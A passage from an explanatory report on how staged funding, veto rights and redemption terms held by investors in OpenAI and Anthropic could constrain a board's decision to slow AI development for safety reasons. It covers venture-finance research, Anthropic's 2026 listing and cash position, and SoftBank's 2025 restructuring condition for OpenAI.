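# Staged funding, veto rights and redemption terms held by investors in frontier AI companies

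## How investors in AI companies acquire power over decisions

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models, order computing capacity long before they use it and have raised very large sums from investors to pay for it. Investors who provide billions of dollars usually attach conditions. Many pay in tranches, which are instalments due only if agreed events have happened. Some hold shares with a veto over certain decisions, or a right to make the company return their money. Venture investors have long used such terms to guard against dilution and founders who change course. In AI, the terms may also affect safety decisions. If the board of OpenAI or Anthropic one day decides, for safety reasons, to delay a model's release, stop training or cut spending on development, an investor who expects to lose money from the slowdown may have a contractual way to resist it or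 to make the company pay for it.

### Shares, votes and valuations

Common stock usually carries one vote per share and a proportionate claim on whatever remains after the company has paid everyone who ranks higher. Preferred stock adds rights, such as first claim on the proceeds of a sale or a separate vote on some decisions. Start-ups usually sell preferred stock to investors and give common stock to founders and employees. The US National Venture Capital Association's model charter, the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, makes common shareholders' rights to votes, dividends and sale proceeds "subject to and qualified by" the rights of preferred shareholders.

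Forge Global's *Anthropic stock*, a data page of a marketplace for private shares, lists one series of Anthropic preferred stock at $259.14 a share. The series has a liquidation preference of one times that price, converts into common stock one for one, and is "non-participating". If someone buys the company, a holder can either take back $259.14 a share before common shareholders receive anything or convert and receive the same price as they do. "Non-participating" means the holder cannot do both. The holder would claim the $259.14 in a sale worth $100 per common share and convert in one worth $600. These terms give the holder no say in running the company. Preferred stock usually converts into common stock when a company lists on an exchange, which ends the rights specific to it.

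Some common shares carry no vote. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, describes Class A stock with one vote per share and Class N stock with none, except where the law requires one. The two classes otherwise differ only in their conversion rights. Class N holders are mainly business partners, and their shares generally convert to Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus for the holdings of Amazon (14.6 percent of the company) and Google (13.4 percent), which are all in Class N, so the two together own 28 percent of Anthropic without a vote on general matters.

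The size of an investor's stake depends on the company's valuation. A pre-money valuation is the agreed worth of the company before the new investment, and a post-money valuation includes that investment. When the valuation is very high, even an enormous investment buys a small share of any vote. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a post-money valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The pre-money valuation was therefore $900 billion, and the new investors bought 65/965 of the company, or about 6.7 percent. Dividing by the pre-money valuation, a common mistake, would give 7.2 percent.

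### Why an investor must bargain for a say

A larger stake gives an investor only limited additional power over decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and section 141(a) of the state's corporation statute puts the board in charge of managing the company unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders elect directors and vote on a few fundamental matters, such as mergers and charter amendments. The board and the executives it appoints decide whether to train a model, when to release it and how much to spend on testing. A shareholder who dislikes their decisions can vote for other directors at the next election, sell their shares, or sue. Outside investors have little influence over board elections at Anthropic, where a trust with no financial interest in the company chooses four of the seven directors and a company of the co-founders casts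 50.1 percent of the vote for the other three.

Both companies are also public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. How far such a purpose would protect a decision to slow down depends on the law of directors' duties.

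An investor who wants more than this must negotiate for it, and the agreed terms can go into either of two kinds of document. One is the charter, or certificate of incorporation, which sets the rights of each class of stock. A company files its charter with the state, and anyone can get a copy. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, for example, draws on current and past versions obtained from Delaware. Charter rights belong to the shares, so they pass to whoever buys the shares. An act that violates the charter is void, and changing the charter takes a board resolution and a shareholder vote.

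An investors' rights agreement or a funding contract binds only those who sign it. If the company breaks it, the investor's usual remedy is damages or a court order requiring the company to comply. The parties can generally keep it secret while the company is private. The same veto could be written into the charter or into one of these contracts, so someone who has read only the charter may not know all the decisions that need an investor's approval.

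A stock listing makes some of these contracts public. Anthropic's registration statement, filed on October 26, 2026, had 33 exhibits, including an investors' rights agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon's cloud subsidiary, Broadcom and Google. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found large parts of the commercial agreements blacked out, under a rule that lets a company omit information it treats as confidential and not material. The omissions include the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the units of computing capacity tied to Amazon's. Outsiders can see that Anthropic might lose money from Google if its revenue falls short, but they cannot calculate whether a six-month delay to a new model would cause such a shortfall. Less is public about OpenAI, which submitted its registration papers confidentially, as CBS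 News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI arms race* reported in June 2026.

### Three levers

Investors can use the rights they have bargained for in three ways:

- They can refuse to pay the next tranche, as SoftBank could have done with part of its 2025 investment if OpenAI had not restructured.
- They can block a decision, as preferred shareholders could if the board agreed to merge the company into a rival and the charter required their consent to any merger.
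- They can demand their money back, as an investor with a redemption right, a right to sell its shares back to the company at a set price, could on the agreed date even if the company had meant to spend the cash on chips.

These powers apply at different times. An investor can pressure a company by withholding a tranche only while money is still due and the company still needs it. A veto, which lawyers call a consent right or, in a charter, a protective provision, can last as long as the investor holds the shares, but it covers only the decisions listed in its terms. A redemption right is most dangerous to a company that has already spent the money, because the company must then repay the investor from reserves or with money from someone new.

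An investor may be able to influence a decision without using any of these rights. Directors know the terms, and may drop a plan that would breach a condition before any investor objects, leaving no refusal or lawsuit for outsiders to find. However, a right does not necessarily amount to pressure. Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights that their shares do not give them, as Zinner observes, but the existence of those rights is not evidence that a supplier has used them against the company.

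### Four kinds of slowdown

Which lever matters depends on what the board decides to slow.

A company that delays a release has already paid for the training but goes without the sales, so it may fail to meet investment terms that depend on revenue. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Unless the contract made an exception, a target missed because of a safety review would be treated the same as one missed because of weak demand. A veto is less likely to matter, because launch dates are ordinary business decisions, which rarely require investors' consent.

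A company that halts or postpones a training run can still earn money from its existing models, so its revenue may hold up for some time. The funding terms at risk are those tied to computing hardware. According to Zinner, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached certain milestones. If Anthropic's board stopped a run on chips already in place and used them to serve customers, the company might not miss any milestones, but postponing the installation of a new cluster could delay AMD's payments.

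A board that wants to cut development spending is limited by contracts the company has already signed. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Some of the counterparties are also investors. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the company's notes in place of rent, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, but 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". An investor in that position can put pressure on the company as its landlord and lender, even if its shares carry no vote.

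**Stopping in order to help another developer.** In a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to artificial general intelligence before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. To keep such a promise, a company might have to hand over model weights, staff or computing capacity, and might earn nothing in return. That could amount to a merger, or to a sale or exclusive licence of its main assets. Investors often hold vetoes over such transactions, and Delaware law requires a shareholder vote on most mergers and on a sale of substantially all the assets. Investors could block this plan with consent rights that give them little power over a decision to delay a product launch.

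The four can also arrive together. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the registration statement, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not pace frontier development on its own and wants the whole industry to do it. If Mowshowitz is right, a major slowdown at Anthropic would probably come as part of an agreement among several developers. Several companies could then fail to meet conditions on revenue and hardware in the same months, and they would be dealing with some of the same investors, since Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have put money into both Anthropic and OpenAI.

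### Who funds OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, when its Class A shares began trading on Nasdaq. The offer price of $83 was above the expected range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. The public offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to shareholders who sold. Anthropic announced that seven companies also bought $26 billion of non-voting Class N stock at the same price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. Amazon did not take part in that sale. Its stake comes from earlier investments, some of them in convertible notes, which were loans that became shares at the listing.

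The listing also weakened investors' power to influence Anthropic by withholding promised money. Google's purchase of about $10 billion counted towards its conditional commitment, reducing the amount still to come from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD paid half of its commitment, $2.5 billion, in the same way. Anthropic no longer has to meet any conditions to keep those sums. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the offering, and Zinner reports that the company expects to retain about $117 billion from the two sales after costs. If Google withheld the last $10 billion, the missing money would equal less than a tenth of what Anthropic had just raised.

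OpenAI is still private and still seeking funding. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, lists Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon among the participants in its $122 billion round of March 2026, along with about two dozen others. SoftBank is another large backer. The company was valued at $852 billion when it filed its confidential papers in June. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By late October the valuation had fallen to $1.25 trillion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the technology fund Coatue leading the round. Sources quoted by Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, called the round a bridge to a listing.

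OpenAI received about $11 billion on November 6 but has struggled to raise the rest of the round. Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of December 1 that OpenAI had cut its target to at most $20 billion and given investors more time to commit, and that one adviser spoke of "lots of arm twisting" with existing backers. OpenAI has also delayed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Deutscher cites a July estimate that the company has committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres. With those bills to pay and up to $9 billion of the round still to raise, OpenAI has more reason than Anthropic to worry about what its next investors will ask for.

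## Why investors pay in instalments and what that does to a board

An investor who pays in instalments has the right, but no duty, to stop paying once it has learned more about the project. Economists call paying in instalments "staging" and value it as an option to abandon the project.

Suppose a project costs 100 and is equally likely to return 180 or 20, all of it to the investor. An investor who pays the whole 100 at the start gets 100 back on average and so expects no profit. Now suppose the investor pays 40 at the start and decides whether to pay the other 60 after learning which outcome is coming. If the project will return 180, the investor pays the 60 and collects the 180. If it will return 20, the investor stops and loses only the first 40, because spending another 60 would bring in only 20.

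- Paid at once: ½ × 180 + ½ × 20 − 100 = 0
- Paid in two instalments: ½ × (180 − 60) + ½ × 0 − 40 = 20

The project is the same in both cases. The investor gains 20 because it avoids a further loss of 40 if the outcome is bad, which has a 50% chance. The option is worth more if the good and bad outcomes are further apart, and if more of the money is still unpaid when the news arrives.

An investor seldom learns the outcome itself and relies instead on a closing condition, such as a revenue figure or a finished product. The investor must pay if the company meets the condition. If the company misses it, the investor may refuse to pay, waive the condition, or offer to pay in return for a lower share price or additional rights. A missed milestone therefore often starts a negotiation, in which the company usually needs the investment more than the investor does.

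Staging can also happen without any such clause, when a company raises a small round, spends it and comes back for another. The price and terms of each new round are open and nobody has to take part, whereas both sides agree on a tranche's price and condition in advance. A board planning a slowdown may be better off with a tranche, because the investor still owes the money if the company meets the condition, even if investors in general have lost enthusiasm for the company.

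### What economists think staging is for

*The Structure and Governance of Venture-Capital Organizations* (Sahlman, 1990) described staging as the most important way venture capitalists control a company. They provide enough money to reach the next milestone and little more, so the managers have to return and justify further spending. Sahlman argued that the threat to abandon a company had to be credible even when the company might be viable. Founders accept the arrangement partly because, if they expect to succeed, they would rather sell a few shares now at a low price and the rest later at a higher one.

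*Staged Financing* (Neher, 1999) considers a different risk, that the founder might leave. Suppose an investor has paid the full 100 and the project will return 180, but only if the founder stays. Without the founder, the assets would sell for 50. The founder can threaten to leave unless the investor accepts a little over 50 of the 180, and an investor who foresees this will not pay the 100. Instalments reduce the problem because each one pays for things that keep some value without the founder, such as a working product, so the investor has more to fall back on before risking the next sum.

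In Neher's model, the founder has power over an investor who has already paid. At a frontier AI company, the investor may have the same kind of power over the board. If the company has signed leases it cannot cancel and is counting on a tranche to pay for them, the board will find it hard to refuse the investor's new demands when the tranche comes due.

In *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, Cornelli and Yosha (2003) argued that managers who fear losing funding have a reason to improve whatever short-term results the investor will look at, even if this harms the project's long-term prospects. The investor then keeps funding projects it should have dropped, and its option to abandon loses value. They argued that convertible securities help because the investor can convert its claim into shares if the results look very good. The investor then takes more of the gains, so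 managers who exaggerate give away part of their own stake.

The model is about money, but it also applies to safety work. A company that needs to release an AI model by a certain date can meet the date by testing it less, and an investor who sees only the release date will not notice.

### What venture contracts contain

*Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) tested the theory of staged funding on a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms, treating shorter gaps between funding rounds as a sign of closer monitoring. Investors monitored more closely in industries where companies had few tangible assets, spent heavily on research, or had market values far above the book value of their assets. In those industries, an investor who stays too long has little to sell, and outsiders find it hard to judge whether managers are spending well.

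Frontier AI companies fit that description, and they do raise money often. Anthropic listed its stock only six months after its $65 billion round in May. But this is weak evidence that investors were keeping its funding rounds close together to monitor it. A company whose costs grow so quickly has to raise money frequently anyway.

Gompers studied the spacing of rounds. The best-known evidence on the terms within a round comes from Kaplan and Strömberg (2003), who obtained the contracts for 213 investments in 119 companies by 14 venture capital firms. The investments date from the late 1980s to April 1999. Investors committed a median of $4.5 million per round and paid a median of $3.6 million at closing. In almost 15 percent of the rounds, they paid only part of the commitment at closing and made the rest depend on later events. In two rounds, they paid 5 percent up front.

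| Term in the contract | All rounds | Company's first venture round |
|---|---|---|
| Investors hold back part of the committed money until the company meets conditions | 14.6% | 20.4% |
| Voting control can change hands depending on later events | 17.8% | 24.5% |
| Investors gain board seats or control if the company does badly | 18.4% | 21.1% |
| Any right depends on later events, apart from the founder staying | 52.6% | 60.2% |

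Conditional rights of some kind were common, while conditional funding appeared in about one round in seven. Funding most often depended on the company taking a particular action, such as hiring an executive, completing a business plan or starting to develop new facilities. This was the case in 8.9 percent of all rounds. Funding depended on financial results in 4.2 percent, and on other measures of performance, such as a finished clinical test or an approved patent, in 3.3 percent. Under one contract, investors released funds only if the founder still worked at the company.

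Control could also depend on the company's results. In one contract, investors took voting control if earnings fell below a threshold, and in another they gained three board seats if the company's net worth dropped too low. Kaplan and Strömberg found that investors with majorities of the votes and the board were also more likely to make funding conditional.

In a later study, *Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions*, Kaplan and Strömberg (2004) examined investors' own written analyses of 67 investments by 11 venture firms. Conflicts of interest between managers and investors seemed to shape the contracts, as did the possibility that founders might hold out for better terms. The second finding gives some support to Neher. A wish to spread risk between the two sides did not seem to matter.

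It is unclear how much of this carries over to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's May round was more than 14,000 times the median commitment in the 2003 study. Nearly two-fifths of the rounds in that study went to companies with no revenue, and venture investors typically held about half of the claim on a company's value. They had a majority of the votes in 53 percent of the rounds even if management met every target, whereas no outside investor in Anthropic has anything close to that position.

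The sample has its own problems. The two economists already knew the 14 firms, and the contracts cover only 59 percent of the venture rounds that the 119 companies completed. The economists thought the sample leaned, if anything, towards better-than-average investors. More importantly, the contracts show what investors had the right to do, but not how often they refused to pay after a missed milestone or whether any company missed one because its board was being careful.

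Kaplan and Strömberg think venture capitalists want the company's value to grow and get few or no private benefits from controlling it. Google, Amazon, Broadcom and Nvidia, by contrast, sell computing capacity or equipment to the AI companies they invest in. Such an investor may be slower to withhold a tranche, since some of the money would have come back to it as sales. It may also object more strongly to a cut in development spending, because it would lose orders as well as some of the value of its stake. The venture samples cannot show which of these motives is stronger.

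### How a careful company comes to look like a failing one

The two-instalment example assumes that the investor learns the truth before making the second payment, but a milestone gives the investor less information than that.

Suppose the second payment, still 60, depends on the company releasing a model by a set date. A bad project always misses the date. A good project meets it unless the board delays the release for safety testing, which happens one time in five. Out of 100 projects, 50 are bad and miss the date, 40 are good and meet it, and 10 are good but miss it because of the testing. The investor sees 60 missed dates and cannot tell the 10 careful companies from the 50 failing ones.

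Only one in six of the projects that missed the date is good. If the investor pays the 60 anyway, it can expect to get back only 1/6 × 180 + 5/6 × 20, or about 47, so it refuses. It can therefore cut off the careful company without being hostile to safety or even thinking about it.

This also hurts the investor. Staging was worth 20 to it with perfect information, but is worth only 0.4 × 120 − 40, or 8, when it has just the release date to go on. An investor would therefore gain from a reliable way to find out why a company missed its date. It would also keep paying after a miss if at least a quarter of the companies that missed were good. In this example, that requires boards to delay more than a third of good projects. Where safety delays are rare, investors have good reason to treat a missed date as failure, so a board that delays early on is in a worse position than one that delays after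 many others have done so.

Better information would not always persuade the investor to pay. The calculation assumes that a delay does not reduce the project's return, but a real delay may let a competitor take the customers. If the delay cut the good project's return from 180 to 50, the investor would refuse to pay another 60 even if it knew exactly why the board had waited. The investor would also leave out any harm the delay prevented to people outside the company, which the directors of a public benefit corporation have to weigh but investors generally do not.

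The time limits in ordinary venture contracts are short enough for this to matter. Leaving aside terms tied to founders' continued employment, about 55 percent of the contingencies in the Kaplan and Strömberg contracts had a deadline, typically 12 to 18 months after closing. A six-month safety review would take a third to a half of that time. A board can avoid the problem by negotiating later dates or milestones that do not depend on a release, but it has to do so before it knows which model will cause concern.

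Economists call part of this problem gaming. If a contract rewards only one of several tasks, people neglect the others. The theoretical work that Kaplan and Strömberg review recommends weaker incentives and more use of judgement in such cases. Investors may behave this way. In Kaplan and Strömberg's own data, contracts in volatile, research-intensive industries relied less on explicit targets for founders' shares and more on founders staying in their jobs. This pattern concerns founders' pay, not tranches, but the reasoning would also apply to a milestone for an AI company, because a fixed target distorts work more when good work is harder to measure.

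### The investors' side of the argument

Investors can reasonably reply that without staging the company might not get the money at all. If the good outcome in the example had a 45 percent chance instead of 50, an investor who had to pay the full 100 at once would expect to lose 8 and would decline. With instalments of 40 and 60, the same investor would expect to gain 14 and would fund the company, because they could leave before paying the second instalment.

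Investors' ability to leave also limits waste. In the bad case, the project would have spent 60 to produce 20, and staging frees the 60 for a better use. An AI company that has to show results before it receives billions more is less likely to spend money on a data centre it does not need. Staging does not always work against safety either. An investor who thought a developer reckless could withhold a tranche, although nothing obliges an investor to do so.

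Staging has drawbacks for investors too. *Flexibility Versus Agency* (Roth, 2018) models the choice as a trade-off. Raising more money at the start makes a project cheaper to run, but it worsens the problem of managers pursuing their own aims, and the investor gives up the value of waiting. A company buying computing capacity has reason to want money up front, because capacity ordered years ahead can be much cheaper than capacity rented at short notice.

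Economists treat managers' freedom from investors as a drawback because managers may use it to waste money. But a board needs some of that freedom if it wants to be able to slow down AI development for safety reasons when investors object. Contracts that reduce waste will generally reduce this freedom too, unless they distinguish wasteful spending from safety decisions.

The case for paying in instalments is stronger than the case for any particular milestone. SoftBank's 2025 condition that OpenAI restructure, for example, concerned the company's legal form, not its research progress. An investor can keep the option to abandon a failing company without tying payment to a model's release date.

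### Why the threat depends on runway

A refusal to pay hurts most when a company is about to run out of money. A company's runway is how long its cash will last at its current rate of spending. If it has $12 billion and spends $1 billion a month more than it earns, its runway is a year. If an investor then withholds an expected $6 billion, the company loses six months of future runway but still has a year to find another investor. If it had only $2 billion, it would have two months, and its board would probably accept almost any terms.

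A slowdown also changes the runway. Delaying a release shortens it because the company loses revenue. The company can save money and extend the runway by no longer renting capacity for a training run, but only if the contract lets it stop.

In 2025, OpenAI had reason to worry about its next instalment. The Information, a technology news site, reported figures that the company had given shareholders. OpenAI spent $2.5 billion more than it took in during the first half of the year, and it expected the gap to reach $8.5 billion for the full year. It held about $17.5 billion at the end of June, enough to last about a year and a half if the gap stayed at the $6 billion expected for the second half.

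About $10 billion of OpenAI's cash had arrived only in April, as the first payment in the round that SoftBank led. Without it, OpenAI would have had some $7.5 billion, enough for seven or eight months. OpenAI was still due more from that round than it had in the bank, and part of that money was subject to SoftBank's condition. A board in that position could refuse an investor's demand, but it would need other funding quite soon.

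Anthropic was in a very different position in late 2026, because it still had most of the $141 billion it had raised. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives a lower figure of $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, probably because the accounts in the October filing ended on June 30. The November amendment supports the higher figure for the end of September. The Chinese financial news report *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (东方财富网, 2026) lists $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at that date, a total of $131.9 billion, plus $14.8 billion of available credit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports almost the same combined figure for cash, investments and credit, $146.6 billion.

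Anthropic was also not using up this money to run its business. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they consumed, and it spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital goods. Its reported net loss of about $80 billion for the same period came mostly from revaluing its convertible notes, which used no cash. The third quarter was weaker, with an operating loss of $567 million, but operating cash flow for the first nine months still reached $6.6 billion, so the third quarter added roughly $2.7 billion.

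A company that takes in more cash than it spends has an unlimited runway by the usual definition. Including the proceeds of the November share sales, Anthropic has reserves of about $249 billion before subtracting any spending since September, so it could easily do without the last $10 billion from Google.

A slowdown would test this strength harder, because the bills would continue. About 70 percent by value of the $630 billion in computing contracts that Tully counted are non-cancellable, so Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. If it stopped a training run, it could let some of its short-term rentals expire, and those are the expensive ones. Rijo quotes the amended filing, in which Anthropic attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme.

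If a slowdown froze Anthropic's quarterly revenue at the third quarter's $17 billion, the company would take in $68 billion over a year, a little less than the $70.7 billion due on commitments in the twelve months after September. If the slowdown instead halved revenue, Anthropic would fall about $37 billion short on those commitments alone, before salaries and other costs. Covering that shortfall would take roughly 15 percent of its reserves, so the company could survive such a year without asking any investor for help.

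Anthropic could not fund a pause from its reserves indefinitely. Its total commitments, roughly $900 billion, are more than three times those reserves. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, points out that its annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending. A pause of a few months would leave Anthropic's investors with little to threaten it with. During a pause of several years, it might have to raise money again, on whatever conditions new investors set.

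## SoftBank's 2025 condition that OpenAI restructure

In 2025, half the money in OpenAI's largest funding round depended on the company changing its structure. On March 31, SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor run by Masayoshi Son, agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI Global, LLC, the for-profit company that OpenAI's nonprofit parent controlled. The contract is unpublished. The best public record of its terms is SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), a notice to SoftBank's shareholders.

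### Two payments and whose money they were

SoftBank split the investment into two closings, the dates on which investors pay and receive their stake, both priced at a pre-money valuation of $260 billion. The first closing, of $10 billion, was due in April 2025. The size of the second, due in December, depended on whether OpenAI Global had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025 or, "in certain circumstances", early 2026. If it had, it would receive up to $30 billion more; otherwise it would receive $10 billion more, for a total of $20 billion. SoftBank repeated the phrase "in certain circumstances" in its May accounts without defining it.

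SoftBank planned to syndicate $10 billion of the investment, meaning it would pass that part on to co-investors. Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*, lists Microsoft, Coatue, Altimeter and Thrive Capital among them and gives the planned split for each closing. In August the parties raised the maximum investment to $41 billion and reserved the extra $1 billion for co-investors.

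| | First closing, April 2025 | Second closing as planned | Second closing if OpenAI missed the condition | Second closing as paid, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | $7.5bn | $22.5bn | $10bn | $22.5bn |
| Co-investors | $2.5bn | $7.5bn | Unclear | $8.5bn |
| Total | $10bn | $30bn | $10bn, plus anything from co-investors | $31bn |

The uncertainty in the fourth column arises because, under the notice, syndication would not reduce SoftBank's own $10 billion if OpenAI missed the condition. Co-investors might therefore have added to that amount, but SoftBank did not announce any commitment from them.

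SoftBank's own second payment would have fallen by $12.5 billion. The other $7.5 billion that OpenAI stood to lose would have come from co-investors. News reports often blurred this distinction. Ghaffary's source said SoftBank could cut its total contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion, which fits the notice only if SoftBank had kept the whole first closing. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* describes a right to "claw back" $10 billion. SoftBank had a right to pay less, but it had no announced right to recover money it had already paid, unlike the investors who had negotiated a refund clause in OpenAI's 2024 round.

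### Waterfalls and profit caps

A waterfall is the order in which a company shares out its profits, or the proceeds of a sale, among those with a claim on them. One group receives money up to a limit, and the rest flows down to the next group. In OpenAI's waterfall, these limits were called profit caps. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

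Suppose an investor pays 10 for half of a company, with returns capped at three times the investment, and a nonprofit owns the other half. If the company pays out 40 in total, each side gets 20 and the cap has no effect. If it pays out 100, the investor gets only 30 and the nonprofit gets 70, whereas each would get 50 without the cap. A cap therefore reduces investors' returns only if the company does extremely well, but the reduction can be large.

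SoftBank had reason to care about that case. In its notice, it said its mission was to realise "Artificial Super Intelligence" and called OpenAI the partner closest to artificial general intelligence. If it was right, OpenAI's profits might one day be large enough for a cap to matter.

A recapitalization replaces one set of ownership claims with another. SoftBank's first payment bought "convertible interest rights" in OpenAI Global. Once OpenAI met the condition, the rights would convert into preferred shares of a new company. Those shares would carry a one-times liquidation preference and convert automatically into common stock if the company went public.

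### "For-profit" in the press, "waterfall" in the notice

At the end of March 2025, Singh reported in *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion* that SoftBank could shrink the round if OpenAI failed to become a for-profit company. A source told Ghaffary that the planned restructuring would make the for-profit arm independent of the nonprofit.

Taken literally, the first description makes little sense, because SoftBank was investing in a company that was already for-profit. The second describes what OpenAI then intended to do. SoftBank's announced condition was narrower than either. It covered how OpenAI Global divided its profits, but not who would appoint the directors or whether the nonprofit would stay in charge. The unpublished contract may define the condition in more detail, so the notice does not establish that SoftBank was indifferent to control.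 But the difference in wording mattered five weeks later, when OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control.

### From the May reversal to the December payment

OpenAI was planning to restructure before SoftBank set its deadline. Its 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, and investors in that autumn's round had given it two years to make the changes, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). SoftBank's condition moved that deadline roughly ten months earlier.

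OpenAI also needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to block the restructuring, because they supervise charities and OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware corporation based in California. In April 2025, the group Not for Private Gain asked both attorneys general to investigate and block the plan. Fortune reported that former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, signed an open letter opposing it.

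On May 5, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit as a large shareholder. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general. In the same announcement, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI would replace its capped-profit structure with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". OpenAI had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control but kept its plan to remove the profit caps, the change SoftBank had asked for in its notice.

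SoftBank accepted this within days. Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, told reporters that "nothing has really changed" and that OpenAI still had to finish restructuring by the end of the year, NBC DFW reported. Asked about obstacles, he said some parties might intervene but that this was "out of our control". Microsoft, whose consent OpenAI also needed, had not yet agreed. SoftBank Group (2025) restated the condition in the same words in its accounts that month.

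In October, SoftBank's board approved the remaining $22.5 billion, provided that OpenAI completed the restructuring, according to a source quoted by The Information. OpenAI announced on October 28 that it had done so. Holders of convertible interest rights received preferred shares in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a 26 percent stake worth $130 billion. The foundation can appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors.

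SoftBank paid on December 26, five days before the original deadline. The payment brought its stake to about 11 percent, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

### Why SoftBank paid although the nonprofit kept control

The simplest explanation for SoftBank paying the full amount is that OpenAI had met the condition to restructure. Investors now held ordinary preferred stock, with no cap on its value, in a company that could go public. The announced terms gave SoftBank no grounds to pay less.

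Nonprofit control may also have been less of a setback for investors than it appeared. Obsolete argues that the new arrangement turned the nonprofit from a direct manager into a shareholder with the power to hire and fire directors, a role much more familiar to investors. Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Goto, SoftBank's finance chief, said that the company had expected a similar outcome. That is hard to reconcile with the plan Ghaffary's source had described only weeks before, and Goto had reason to sound calm because SoftBank had just borrowed billions to make the first payment.

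By the autumn SoftBank also had a strong financial motive to pay, because OpenAI's value had risen and SoftBank could still buy at the price fixed in March. That price valued OpenAI at $300 billion after the planned round, while the foundation's 26 percent stake, at $130 billion, implies a valuation of $500 billion. SoftBank Group's *Q2 FY2025 Earnings Results Investor Briefing* (2025) valued the right to make the second investment at $8.0 billion on September 30, four weeks before OpenAI finished restructuring. The right was worth $12.0 billion by the day of payment, when SoftBank paid $22.5 billion for shares it recorded at $34.5 billion.

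If SoftBank had paid only $10 billion that day, it would have given up 12.5/22.5 of the gain, or about $6.7 billion. Sahlman argued that staging works only if the investor's threat to walk away is credible. SoftBank's threat was much less credible in December than in April, because by then walking away would have meant giving up the chance to buy at a bargain price.

A contract amendment supports this reading. SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) discloses that in October 2025 SoftBank and OpenAI changed their contract so that SoftBank could invest the full $22.5 billion "regardless of whether certain conditions were satisfied". The report does not name the conditions or give the day, so the change may have come before or after OpenAI finished restructuring. If restructuring was one of the conditions, SoftBank had gained the right to invest the full amount even if OpenAI failed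 to restructure.

An investor can usually waive its own protection without permission, but SoftBank may have needed an amendment because, under the March terms, a missed deadline may have reduced the amount it was entitled to invest as well as the amount it owed. OpenAI could then have sold the remaining shares to someone else at a higher price. The accounts describe the amendment as enabling SoftBank to invest, not as committing it to do so. The amendment therefore shows that SoftBank wanted to keep its place in the round, though OpenAI may still have been unsure of receiving the money until the restructuring closed.

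Fortune (2025) reported that SoftBank sold its remaining Nvidia shares in October, and that Goto said the company had to sell existing assets because of the size of its investment in OpenAI that year.

### What missing the deadline would have cost

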